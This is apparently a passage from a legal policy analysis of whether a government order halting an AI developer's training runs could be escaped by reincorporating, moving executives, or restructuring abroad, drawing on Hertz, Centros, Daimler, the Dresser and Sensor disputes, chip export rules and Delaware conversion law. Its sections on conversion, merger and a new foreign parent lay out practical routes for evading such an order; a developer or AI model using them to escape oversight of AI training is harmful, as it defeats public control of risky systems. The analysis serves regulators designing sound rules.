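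Hertz had its headquarters in New Jersey. California accounted for 273 of its 1,606 rental locations, about 2,300 of its 11,230 full-time employees and $811 million of its $4.371 billion in annual revenue. These shares, between 17% and 21%, were well above those of any other state, and the lower courts held that Hertz was a citizen of California.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and held that a corporation's principal place of business is its "nerve center", the place where its senior officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. Measuring business activity state by state would make nearly every national retailer a citizen of California, because so many people live there. The court also wanted a simple test, so that parties would not spend time and money arguing about which court should hear them. It accepted that the test would sometimes produce odd results.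 For example, a company whose visible business is almost all in New Jersey has its principal place of business in New York if its top officers run it from just across the river.

Justice Breyer's opinion for the court included safeguards against manipulation. A mail drop, a bare office with a computer, the site of an annual executive retreat or an office that directors visit only for board meetings is not a nerve center. A company cannot prove where its headquarters is just by naming an address in a securities filing. If a court finds an attempt at manipulation, it should look for the place of actual direction and control.

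*Hertz* interprets a statute about access to American federal courts and does not decide a company's nationality under international law. But it is the precedent an American judge would probably consult first if, for the purposes of a halt order, Congress defined an American company as one with its principal place of business in the United States. The burden of proof might be a problem for the government. In *Hertz* it fell on the party asserting jurisdiction, and unless Congress provided otherwise, the government would probably have to prove where a developer's executives were working.

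In 1928 the Supreme Court allowed a Kentucky taxi company that had reincorporated in Tennessee, as in Move 1, to sue in federal court, and refused to question its motives. Congress responded in 1958 by amending the statute to count a corporation's principal place of business as well as its place of incorporation. A halt statute that combined the two tests in the same way would cover a developer that made Move 1 or Move 2 alone, but not one that made both.

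### Centros and Überseering

Within the European Union, the real-seat doctrine conflicted with freedom of establishment, the right of companies from one member state to do business in another. The first important case came from Denmark, which did not apply the doctrine. A Danish couple, the Brydes, registered Centros Ltd in England in 1992 with £100 of capital, but the company never traded there. They applied to register a branch in Denmark, where they lived and intended to do all their business. The Danish authorities refused because they considered the branch a way to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner.

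In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark had to register the branch. It held that founders who choose the member state with the least restrictive company law are exercising a treaty right, which is not in itself an abuse. Denmark could still act against fraud, but it could not refuse registration altogether. Some German lawyers argued that the ruling did not affect German doctrine, because Denmark already used the incorporation test.

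The European Court of Justice settled that argument in *Überseering*. Überseering BV, a Dutch company, owned a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf and sued a builder over defective work on them. The German courts dismissed the case. According to the European Court of Justice, the regional appeal court found that the company's actual centre of administration had moved to Düsseldorf once two Germans had bought its shares, so it had no legal capacity in Germany and could not sue there. Another German court had nevertheless ordered Überseering to pay its architects, so the company could apparently still be sued in Germany.

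The finding about Düsseldorf deserves some scepticism. A change of shareholders is evidence of who controls a company, but it does not by itself show where the company is run. A better reason for the finding is that all of Überseering's directors lived in Germany, according to worker-participation.eu, a website on employee rights. The European Court of Justice held in November 2002 that Germany had to recognise the legal capacity Überseering had under Dutch law, wherever its managers were, so the court did not need to decide whether the seat had moved. Protecting creditors or employees might justify some restrictions on a foreign company, but not a refusal to accept that it existed.

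The next year, in *Inspire Art*, the court dealt with milder measures. As ECGI summarises the three cases, a member state may not refuse to register a branch of a company from elsewhere in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), deny the company's legal personality or impose special disclosure and liability rules on it. A separate series of cases (*Daily Mail*, *Cartesio* and *Polbud*) deals with what a company's own state may do when the company leaves.

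These rulings would restrict a European home state more than the United States. If France ordered a halt and a French developer became an Irish company while its managers stayed in Paris, France would have to accept that the company was Irish. It could still halt work in France, because the cases do not exempt a foreign company from local law. To forbid the developer's work in a third country, France would have to argue that it may regulate the company as its own national even though it must recognise it as Irish. *Centros* and *Überseering* do not decide that question, but they contain much that the developer's lawyers could cite.

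### Companies from outside the European Union

The European cases bind member states only in their treatment of companies from the European Economic Area. Germany still applies the doctrine to other companies, but with a milder penalty than non-recognition. In *Trabrennbahn* (2008), the Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss stock company managed from Germany as a German partnership, which can sue and be sued but whose members are personally liable for its debts. A Munich court applied the same approach to an English limited company in 2021, after Britain had left the EU. For investors in an AI developer, however, personal liability could be worse than non-recognition.

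A 1954 treaty between the United States and West Germany puts American companies in a better position. Each country agreed to treat companies formed under the other's law as companies of the other and to recognise their legal status. In 2003 the Federal Court of Justice relied on the treaty to recognise a Florida corporation managed from Germany. German courts have not decided whether such a company also needs a genuine link with the United States, but they have accepted fairly slight activity there as enough.

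If State F were Germany, it would therefore still treat the developer as an American company after Move 2, as it agreed to do by treaty. The developer's 3,200 employees in California would easily supply any necessary link to the United States. But an American halt statute that used only the seat test would treat the company as German, so the United States would give up an argument for American nationality that Germany had already accepted.

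Other countries have abandoned the doctrine. Belgium, which wrote it into statute in 1873, adopted the registered office as its test in 2019. A developer planning Move 1 would also have to check State F's law, because a strict real-seat state might refuse to treat a company run from San Francisco as one of its own companies.

### Headquarters in the chip export rules

The United States already uses the location of a company's headquarters to control access to the chips that train AI models. Since November 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China). The requirement also applies if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate group, is headquartered in one of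 those places.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement applies even when the buyer is located elsewhere. A supplier needs a license to sell to a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it does to sell to the parent. The rule combines two of the tests of nationality, since an exporter first traces control to the ultimate parent and then checks where that parent has its headquarters.

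The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and extends this approach to cloud computing. Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in those places. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at a combined 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of computing capacity. The agency counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold just by dividing a customer's computing between sites.

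The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. Companies are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier files certain reports.

The outcome therefore depends on the meaning of "headquartered", which the May guidance does not define. The agency's follow-up, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), answers only one question, about which products the guidance covers. The licensing paragraph for advanced chips in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regional stability* (2026), as it stood in June, used the word without explaining it.

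One scenario in the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) involves a company located in China but headquartered in the United States or an allied country. Having premises in a country is evidently not the same as being headquartered there. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters to investigate a customer's corporate structure and headquarters location thoroughly. The advice is sound, but it does not resolve the case of a customer whose chief executive works in Singapore and whose research chiefs work in Beijing. A court might apply the nerve-center test from *Hertz*, but the government could argue that the case concerned a different phrase in a statute with a different purpose.

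The chip rules can produce the opposite result from the incorporation test. Suppose State F is Singapore. After Move 1, the example company is a Singapore corporation headquartered in San Francisco, and its suppliers can use the exemption to send chips to Singapore. After Move 2, it is a Delaware corporation headquartered in Singapore, and its suppliers need a licence. Neither result makes the company American or Singaporean for other purposes. The agency has authority because the chips remain subject to American export law abroad, and it uses the location of headquarters to decide which customers to restrict.

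### Video boards and companies without a headquarters

All these tests assume that the people who run a company work together somewhere. Video meetings cause the most difficulty for the British test, because it relies heavily on the board. If seven directors join a call from five countries, the board isn't deciding in any single place, and a judge has to look at who prepared the decision and who really made it.

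The *Hertz* test is also hard to apply when executives work in different places. The Supreme Court conceded that some companies divide command among officers who work in several locations and communicate over the internet. It said judges should still look for the center of overall direction, but did not say they would always find one. An AI developer might have its chief executive in State F, its head of research in San Francisco and its finance chief in London. A court would probably give most weight to the chief executive's location, but it could reasonably choose San Francisco if the head of research decided which models to train and the others usually agreed.

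Tax authorities have partly abandoned a general rule for locating a company. The model tax treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which many states copy, used to assign a company resident in two countries to the one where it had its place of effective management. Since 2017 the model has left the two tax authorities to settle each case by agreement. This works for a tax bill, which can wait, but is too slow for an order to stop a training run.

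Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, claimed to have no headquarters. Changpeng Zhao founded it in Shanghai in 2017, and it soon left China for Japan. The Japanese regulator warned it in 2018 for operating without registration. Binance then announced a move to Malta, but the Maltese regulator said in 2020 that it had never licensed the exchange. Zhao said that year that Binance's office was wherever he was. The company that operated the exchange had incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

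The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American derivatives regulator, alleged in 2023 that this was deliberate. Its complaint quoted Zhao as explaining internally that the main exchange did not "land" anywhere to keep countries clean of legal violations. In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to American criminal charges, including breaches of money-laundering and sanctions law, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. In a separate investors' case in 2024, a federal appeals court in New York held that the investors had plausibly alleged transactions in the United States, because they had placed their orders and made their payments there. The court rejected the idea that trades on an exchange without a location happened nowhere. In December 2025 Abu Dhabi's financial free zone licensed Binance's global platform.

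American authorities were able to act against Binance despite its lack of a headquarters because they relied on its American customers and did not need to show that it was an American company. A developer that had stopped selling in the United States and moved its researchers abroad would be harder to reach. If it also had no identifiable headquarters, a halt statute based only on the seat test might not apply to it. The incorporation test avoids this problem because every company has to register somewhere.

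### Where the example company has its seat

Move 1 leaves the company's seat in the United States under every version of the test, because the board and executives stay in San Francisco.

The outcome of Move 2 depends on how much of the company moves. In the example, the board and executives all relocate, but a developer that wanted to leave on paper might send only some of them. The table shows where the seat would be in each case.

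| | Board and executives move to State F | Executives stay in San Francisco, board meets in State F | Executives move to State F, board meets in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and French real seat | State F | Probably United States | Probably State F |
| UK central management and control | State F | State F, if the board really decides | United States, if the board really decides |
| *Hertz* nerve center | State F | United States | State F |

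If everyone in charge moves, all the tests point to State F, even though 80% of the staff remain in California. The lower courts in *Hertz* would have counted those employees, but the Supreme Court's test does not count them. Because relocating a few executives can change the result, the seat test is a weak basis for a halt order against a determined developer. A government that suspected a sham would want travel records, board minutes and the internal approvals for each training run, to find out who made the decisions and where.

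Moves 1 and 2 together also put the seat in State F. In Move 3, the new company's seat is in State F if its own managers work there and make its decisions. If they merely carry out instructions from the Delaware company's executives, then under the reasoning in *Unit Construction*, central management and control would be in San Francisco, even though the Delaware company owns only 49% of the shares.

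## The control test and the conflicts it has caused

Neither Move 1 nor Move 2 changes who owns the example company, so under the control test the developer should be as American after either move as it was before. This makes the test attractive to a home state. But the test began as a wartime rule, and France and the Netherlands resisted when the United States used it in peacetime.

### An English company with German owners

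The Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain) was formed in London in 1905 to sell tyres that a German company made in Germany. When war broke out in August 1914, the German company held 23,398 of the London company's 25,000 shares, and other Germans held all but one of the rest. The last share belonged to the company secretary, Wolter, who was born in Germany and had become a British subject in 1910. All four directors were German. Three lived in Germany, and the fourth left England for Germany when the war began.

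In October 1914 the company sued the carmaker Daimler for about £5,600 owed for tyres delivered before the war. Daimler replied that paying would be trading with the enemy, which was a crime. The Court of Appeal ruled for the tyre company because it considered a company registered and trading in England to be English, whoever held its shares.

The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916), but on a narrow ground. Wolter had instructed the solicitors, and it was enough to strike out the case that the directors had never authorized him to start lawsuits and, as enemies, could no longer give him that authority. Lord Parker, whose opinion three other judges supported, admitted that the court did not strictly need to decide the question of enemy character, but he answered it because it was so important.

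In the law of war, Parker explained, a person's enemy character depends on residence, not birth, so an Englishman who chose to live in Germany counted as an enemy. For companies, Parker treated control as the equivalent of residence. A company registered in Britain could become an enemy if the people in "de facto control of its affairs" lived in an enemy country or took instructions from enemies. Parker did not think registration could serve as the equivalent, because a person can change residence but a company could not change where it was registered. Move 1 raises the opposite problem, because a company can now change its registration too easily.

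The shareholders' nationality was evidence of who gave the instructions, but it was not conclusive. Wolter, the secretary, held only one of the 25,000 shares, so he had good reason to please the other shareholders. The company might therefore have to prove that he was not acting for them.

Two of the eight judges, Lord Shaw and Lord Parmoor, thought the company was not an enemy. Parmoor pointed out that the war had suspended the German owners' rights and that anyone in the London office who contacted them would commit an offence, so on his view the owners had no control. This is a good legal answer, but Parker's point about incentives is more realistic, since Wolter could expect the owners to be back in charge after the war.

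Parker explained why war called for a different rule. In peacetime, company law exists to encourage trade, and treating a company as separate from its shareholders helps do that. The ban on trading with the enemy is "a belligerent's weapon of self-protection", and it would be useless if Germans could avoid it by registering a company in London.

The judgment did not make the company German. Parker thought a company had a nationality only as a figure of speech, and Parmoor observed that a British subject who trades with the enemy is still British. Politicians were less careful about this distinction. Five days after the ruling, Sir J. Lonsdale told the House of Commons that registration did not make a German-controlled company British, and asked the government to list all such firms (Hansard 1916). The minister replied that the decision did not necessarily affect every business then under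 supervision.

*Daimler* also concerned a company in Britain that sought the help of a British court. It gave Britain no authority over companies abroad. A government that uses control to give orders to a foreign company goes further than *Daimler* did. The International Court of Justice later treated even the wartime use of the control test as exceptional.

### Control in American sanctions law

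The United States took that step in its sanctions. Its Cuba rules bind every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (1985) includes American citizens and residents, anyone within the United States and companies organised under American law. It also includes any company, "wherever organized or doing business, that is owned or controlled by" American citizens, residents or companies. The text sets no minimum percentage of ownership and does not define control.

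The Iran rules are more exact. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) forbids a foreign company that a US person owns or controls to deal knowingly with Iran where an American could not. A US person owns or controls the company if that person does any one of the following:

- "Holds a 50 percent or greater equity interest by vote or value"
- "Holds a majority of seats on the board of directors"
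- "Otherwise controls the actions, policies, or personnel decisions of the entity"

The ban applies to the foreign company, but OFAC, the Treasury office that administers American sanctions, imposes the civil penalty on the American owner as if the owner had done the deal itself. This is sensible because the owner usually has assets in the United States and can tell the subsidiary to stop, so American officials do not have to collect a fine in another country. However, this approach depends on the foreign company having an owner with enough power over it to make a fine worthwhile.

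Congress has sometimes passed laws that apply to businesses whether or not they are American-owned, or American in any other sense. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996, as De Schutter describes it, lets Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue anyone who "traffics" in it, and bars the executives and controlling shareholders of businesses that do so from entering the United States.

### The narrower definition in export controls

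The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally defines a US person without a control test. Its definition covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law "including foreign branches", and any person in the United States. The Justice Department uses nearly the same words for companies in its data-security rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *United States person or U.S. person*).

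A branch is part of the company that opened it. If the example company rented an office in State F and hired researchers there, the office would be a branch and the researchers would work for a US person. If it instead formed a State F subsidiary to hire them in the same office, the subsidiary would be a separate company and, under the usual definition, not a US person. Any American citizens among the researchers would still be US persons.

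There are exceptions. The rules against joining foreign boycotts apply to foreign subsidiaries "controlled in fact" by an American company. BIS presumes control when the American company owns 51% of the votes, though evidence can rebut the presumption. The special rules on encryption also define "U.S. subsidiary" broadly.

A halt statute that borrowed the ordinary export-control definition would therefore leave a large gap. The developer could continue its work through a wholly owned subsidiary unless the government showed that the parent, or another American, was taking part. The Iran rules would cover that subsidiary. The disputes below help explain why the United States has not used the Iran model everywhere.

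### Fruehauf and the trailers for China

In 1964 and 1965 the United States embargoed trade with the People's Republic of China, but France did not. Berliet, a French truck maker, ordered trailers and other truck equipment from Fruehauf-France, intending to export them to China. As Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* recounts, American shareholders affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France, and American authorities began to investigate the deal under the Trading with the Enemy Act.

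The Treasury ordered the Detroit company to stop the contract, and the company passed the order on to Fruehauf-France. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France and threatened to claim more than five million francs in damages. The French directors, who were a minority on the board, then went to a local commercial court. In February 1965 the court appointed a temporary administrator to run Fruehauf-France and carry out the contract.

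The American side appealed and lost in Paris that May. The appeal court relied on the French doctrine of abuse of rights, which bars people from using a legal right for an improper end. The majority shareholders had the right to direct the company, but a judge had to put the company's interest before theirs. Cancelling the contract would have ruined the company's finances and reputation and put more than 600 people out of work.

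Fruehauf-France delivered the trailers. The Treasury accepted that the Detroit company no longer controlled its subsidiary and did not punish it. The result shows that a local court can defeat any rule based on control by taking control away from the parent. It also depended on facts that a government lawyer would try to distinguish. The French court was protecting a company with its own workforce and an existing contract. A State F company formed last month to escape a halt order would have a weaker claim to an interest separate from its owners', although State F's judges would decide whether to accept that claim.

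### Dresser France and the Siberian pipeline

Western European countries agreed in the early 1980s to buy Soviet gas from a new pipeline, and their companies won contracts to equip it. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan restricted American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to those making equipment under American licences. The export statute of the time already defined "United States persons" to include foreign subsidiaries (United States Code, *Definitions*, 2014).

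The French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, had agreed in 1981 to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline. Dresser told it to stop work. On 23 August 1982 the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services under a 1959 ordinance meant for national needs. The requisition made delivery a legal duty. Three days later a Soviet ship left Le Havre with the first three compressors.

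No French court had to rule, so the fullest statement of the legal objections came from the European Community. It had protested to Washington earlier that month that the rules broke international law because they applied to European companies acting in Europe. It cited *Barcelona Traction* to argue that the companies were European. This took the judgment beyond its subject, diplomatic protection, but State F would make the same argument.

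The Commerce Department responded on the day the ship sailed by forbidding anyone to supply Dresser France with American goods or technology. The French company lost access to design data held on Dresser's computer in Pittsburgh. It could not obey either government without breaking the other's law. The department later narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment, and Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions on 13 November 1982.

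The United States failed to stop the shipment of the compressors, but it hurt the company that shipped them by withholding American supplies. It could have done this to a company with no American owner, and it imposed the same ban on Creusot-Loire, a French-owned firm in the same contract.

### Sensor and the geophones

The third dispute arose from the same restrictions. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company indirectly owned by Geosource of Houston, had sold 2,400 strings of geophones to a French buyer, CEP. The geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground and help in the search for oil, were going to the Soviet Union. In July 1982 Sensor told CEP that, as an American subsidiary, it had to obey the embargo. CEP sued in The Hague, and on 17 September the president of the district court ordered Sensor to deliver.

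Dutch law governed the contract, so the judge had to decide whether to give the American rule any effect. He considered the grounds on which a state may regulate conduct abroad and found that none justified the rule.

On the nationality principle, the judge relied on a 1956 treaty in which the Netherlands and the United States had agreed that a company formed under either country's law belonged to that country, so Sensor was Dutch. In June 1982, three days before Reagan announced the extended restrictions, the United States Supreme Court had read a similar treaty with Japan the same way, holding that a Japanese trading house's New York subsidiary was a company of the United States and not of Japan. The American government was therefore treating foreign subsidiaries of American companies as American, even though its own courts did not treat American subsidiaries of foreign companies as foreign.

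The judge indicated that the answer might be different for a company that Americans had set up abroad to evade American jurisdiction, but nobody alleged this of Sensor. He also accepted that a state may act abroad to protect its security, but did not think the foreign policy behind the pipeline embargo qualified. He found that the effects doctrine did not apply because a Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect in the United States.

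A halt order would have a stronger case on both of the points the judge left open. A developer that forms a company in State F a week after the order looks much more like an evader than Sensor did, and a government that fears an AI system could attack its networks is defending its security more directly than one that opposes a gas pipeline. But State F's courts could ignore the judge's concessions, because they were not needed for the result and came in a first-instance ruling in urgent proceedings. In 1987, five years after the pipeline dispute, the American Law Institute also issued a rule against regulating foreign companies through their American owners, which suggests that the objections had persuaded many American lawyers.

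### The 50% affiliates rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps lists of foreign companies to which suppliers may not send certain goods without a licence. A listed company could often avoid the restriction by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 the affiliates rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

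If one listed company owns 30% of a Singapore business and another owns 25%, the rule applies because together they own 55%, even though neither could outvote the other shareholders on its own. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations, the business is subject to the strictest of its listed owners' restrictions. A supplier that cannot work out the ownership percentage must resolve the doubt or get a licence.

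Ownership is the only test under the affiliates rule. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports the agency's view that the rule does not cover a company that listed parties control without owning half of it. A large minority stake or shared directors are only a warning sign that calls for further checks. The rule would therefore not cover a company in which a listed company held 49% and could choose the whole board. An American owner in that position would meet two of the three conditions in the Iran rules.

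BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 for one year, as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China also extended its suspension of some restrictions by two months, which Beijing linked to its latest trade talks with Washington. As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

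The rule restricts what others may send to the Singapore business, and its legal basis is American authority over the goods. It avoids the objection that succeeded in The Hague because it does not treat the business as Chinese or regulate its conduct. A home state could use the same model to restrict supplies to a developer that has left, but not to forbid research that needs no controlled American goods or technology.

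### When no one owner has half

Unlike Fruehauf-France, Dresser France and Sensor, the example company has no American parent, because its 70% American ownership is spread among holders who each own 12% or less. Whether the company is American under the control test after Move 1 depends on whether the law requires a single controlling American owner or adds all the American holdings together.

The Iran rules refer to "a United States person", in the singular. No single American has half the shares, and presumably none holds a majority of the board seats. The third condition, control by other means, is more promising for the government, which could point to a founder whom the board always follows, if the company has one. The government might also argue that the singular includes the plural, as it ordinarily does in an act of Congress. That reading is awkward because the penalty clause fines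 the person who owns or controls the foreign company, and it would be strange to fine thousands of small shareholders for a decision none of them could have prevented.

The Cuba rules refer to "persons", in the plural, which suggests that American holdings are added together. If so, a combined 70% would be more than enough. But the text does not say so, and a developer facing a penalty would argue that "owned" requires owners who act together.

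Other American rules expressly add holdings together. The foreign-investment screening rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign entity*, do not treat a company organised abroad as foreign if it can show that US nationals ultimately own a majority of its equity. The export-control definition of a United States airline requires that Americans hold at least 75% of the votes, that the company be incorporated in the US and that its management be mostly American.

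| Rule | How it counts ownership | The example company after Move 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran sanctions | One US person with 50%, a board majority or control by other means | Probably outside the rule |
| Encryption exports | One US entity with at least 25% and no equal or larger holder, or certain management rights | Outside the rule |
| Cuba sanctions | US persons, apparently together, with no percentage | Probably inside the rule |
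| Investment screening | US nationals together, with a majority | Not foreign, if it proves the majority |
| US airline definition | US citizens together, with 75% of the votes | Fails on ownership and incorporation |

The results are the same after Move 2, except that the company would meet the airline rule's requirement of American incorporation. However, the 25% test for encryption would cover the new company in Move 3, where the Delaware company keeps 49% of it.

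The Gulf fund is the largest shareholder, with 20%, but in the investment-screening examples in the Code of Federal Regulations, control depends on an investor's rights as well as the size of its stake. In one example, a foreign investor buys 20% of an American business under an irrevocable agreement that prevents it from controlling the business. A fund with the same stake and the power to choose the chief executive would be in a quite different position. A regulator would need to read the shareholder agreements, which are often confidential, as well as the share register.

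A legislature could settle much of this by choosing an aggregate test and a percentage. In 1916 Parker considered whether a company might be an enemy if half, three-fifths or five-eighths of its shareholders were. He thought Parliament could fix such a figure but no court could. He also saw that counting shareholders differs from counting shares, since half the shareholders might hold only a sixth of the shares.

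Ownership would still be difficult to prove, because a share register may list an American bank or fund that holds the shares for foreigners, or a foreign one that holds them for Americans. In investment screening, the company has to prove American ownership and will want to, because that exempts it from the rules for foreign investors. But a developer trying to avoid a halt order would have strong reason to keep its records vague. The halt statute should therefore presume that a company that was American before the order is still American-owned unless the company proves otherwise.

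### How far a halt order could rely on control

The best argument for the control test is that companies can't easily avoid it with paperwork. A company can reincorporate with a filing and a vote, and it can relocate its board by flying directors to meetings abroad, but changing its ownership requires investors to give up significant money or power. To reduce the Americans' share from 70% to 50%, the example company would have to issue 40 new shares to foreigners for every 100 it has now. A developer raising a great deal of capital could do that, but the new investors would then own more than a quarter of the company.

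The main argument against the test is that several states can claim the same company. After Moves 1 and 2 together, State F could claim the developer by incorporation and by seat, while the United States could claim it by ownership. The Gulf state might also pass a law covering any company in which its fund was the largest shareholder. If the United States ordered the research to stop and State F ordered it to continue, the developer would face conflicting orders, as Dresser France did in August 1982. In all three disputes, the local authorities had the factory, the staff and the courts in their territory, and the American order did not prevail.

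The United States may still prefer making an unwelcome claim to making none. A claim based on control would give American courts a ground for penalties against assets in the United States, even if State F rejected the claim. It would also make it harder for the developer to say that it had left lawfully.

For a company without a dominant owner, though, adding the shareholders together may establish that the company is American, but it does not identify an American who can stop the training run. Fruehauf-France's parent company in Detroit could tell it to cancel a contract. An investor with 12% of the example company can only vote, complain or sell, and selling to a foreign buyer would reduce the company's American ownership. The executives and researchers can stop the work, and they are still in California after Move 1.

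## How a company reincorporates abroad and what duties survive the move

To carry out Move 1, the example company's lawyers could convert it into a State F company, merge it into one, or put a new State F parent above it. Each route leaves a State F company at the head of the business, but they differ in what happens to the Delaware corporation that received the halt order, and therefore in who must obey the order afterwards.

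### Conversion under section 390

In a conversion, a company moves from one state's law to another's but remains the same legal person. The Delaware Code's *Domestication of non-United States entities* and the sections after it cover moves into and out of Delaware. Section 390 covers Delaware corporations that move to another country.

The board first adopts a resolution that names the destination and recommends the move. The company then gives every stockholder, including holders of nonvoting shares, at least 20 days' notice of a meeting. Holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must approve the move. Until August 2023, the holders of every share had to approve, so any one of them could block it.

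In the example, the Gulf fund and the other foreign investors hold 30%. If each share carries one vote, they need just over 20% more, which is less than a third of the American-held shares. A private company may not have to hold a meeting, because Delaware lets stockholders act by written consent unless the charter forbids it. A few large investors could approve the move in a day. A charter or stockholder agreement from before August 2023 may slow them down, because one that restricts mergers generally restricts a transfer abroad as well.

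After the vote, the company files a certificate of transfer with Delaware's Secretary of State. The certificate names the destination and the resulting company. In it, the company agrees that anyone enforcing an obligation that arose while it was a Delaware corporation may serve legal papers on it through the Secretary of State. When the certificate takes effect, the company stops being a Delaware corporation. It does not have to wind up its business or pay its creditors first, or give Delaware a reason for leaving.

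Section 390 also lets a company keep its Delaware incorporation when it adds a foreign one. The company files a slightly different certificate and, under Delaware law, becomes a single entity existing under two legal systems. A developer trying to escape a halt order would not choose this option, but Congress could make it the only kind of conversion open to AI developers. The company would then still be American under the incorporation test.

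State F has to accept the company too. Switzerland has accepted large foreign companies, including the insurer ACE, which moved there from the Cayman Islands in 2008 without liquidation, according to *Immigration von Kapitalgesellschaften in die Schweiz*. Kanton Zug's guidance sheet for incoming companies, *Merkblatt über die Sitzverlegung einer ausländischen Gesellschaft in die Schweiz* (2023), requires proof that the company can adapt to a Swiss legal form and has moved the centre of its business to Switzerland. Taken literally, the second requirement rules out Move 1 on its own, because the centre of the business stays in San Francisco. But the canton gives written confirmation from the company's own management as an example of acceptable proof, so the check is not demanding.

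### Merger into a foreign company

The developer could instead merge with a State F company, which its lawyers may have formed for the purpose, and let the State F company survive. The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* requires the board of each merging company to approve a merger agreement. Holders of a majority of the voting shares must also approve it, and the company files the agreement or a certificate of merger. Delaware uses much the same procedure for a merger with a foreign company, if the foreign law does not prohibit the merger. The Delaware corporation ceases to exist once the merger takes effect.

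When a Delaware company reincorporates abroad by merging into a foreign company, Delaware law makes the foreign company responsible for the old company's debts and duties as if it had incurred them itself. Any civil, criminal or administrative case against the old company continues as though the merger had not happened. The foreign company must also accept service of legal papers in Delaware for the old company's obligations.

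A merger can cause trouble with contracts and licences that the old company may not assign, because a different company now holds them. Conversion avoids most of those disputes, since under section 390 the company transfers nothing. This may partly explain why, as Emeritz and Schoenberg report in *Conversion, Domestication, Transfer, and Continuation of Entities under the DGCL*, many companies that moved in response to tax and regulatory changes used the conversion and transfer provisions. In either case, stockholders who vote against the move may be able to make the company buy their shares at a price that a Delaware court sets. For a private developer with a very high valuation, buying those shares could cost more than the rest of the move.

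### A new foreign parent

In the third route, lawyers form a State F company, which forms a Delaware subsidiary with no business. That subsidiary merges into the developer, which survives. The developer's stockholders approve the merger by majority vote, as in other mergers, and receive shares in the State F company in place of their old ones. The developer files a certificate of merger and becomes a wholly owned subsidiary of the State F company. American tax law may still treat the new parent as domestic.

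This is the weakest route for escaping a halt order. The developer is still a Delaware corporation and still employs the researchers, and the order binds it as before. The State F parent could try to take over the models and the staff, but the developer, now its subsidiary, would have to hand them over, and a well-drafted order would forbid that.

| Route | Who votes | What the developer files in Delaware | What happens to the Delaware corporation |
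|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Majority of voting shares | Certificate of transfer | It continues as the same legal person under State F law |
| Merger into a State F company | Majority of voting shares | Merger agreement or certificate of merger | It ceases to exist, and the State F company takes on its duties |
| New State F parent | Majority of voting shares | Certificate of merger | It continues as a Delaware subsidiary |

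### Langdock's move to Germany

Langdock, a German start-up that sells businesses a platform for using AI models and agents, moved its parent company from the United States to Germany in 2026. In June it emerged that an American company, Langdock Inc., owned all of the German operating company, Langdock GmbH. Steiger (2026) reports in *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* that the founders changed this by having a German shelf company, renamed Langdock Holding SE, take over all the shares in the GmbH from Langdock Inc. The American company has since become an LLC, and the GmbH still runs the service.

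This resembles the third route, except that a new parent is normally placed above the American company, and Langdock instead moved its operating business out from under it. Langdock Inc., the American company, would ordinarily have kept any duties it owed, but it no longer owns the business. A creditor or regulator would have had to pursue whatever Langdock Inc. received for the shares, or persuade a court to hold the German company responsible.

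The move was highly unusual and cost Langdock millions, according to Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026). Langdock said it wanted to become a "European hyperscaler", a cloud provider on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Gegen den Trend* adds that the company plans to invest in its own data centre for the sake of digital sovereignty. Langdock also had a commercial reason to move, because its selling point is European compliance and its American ownership had already drawn public criticism, according to Steiger and Von Gunten in the data protection podcast *DAT431 KI-Dienst Langdock*.

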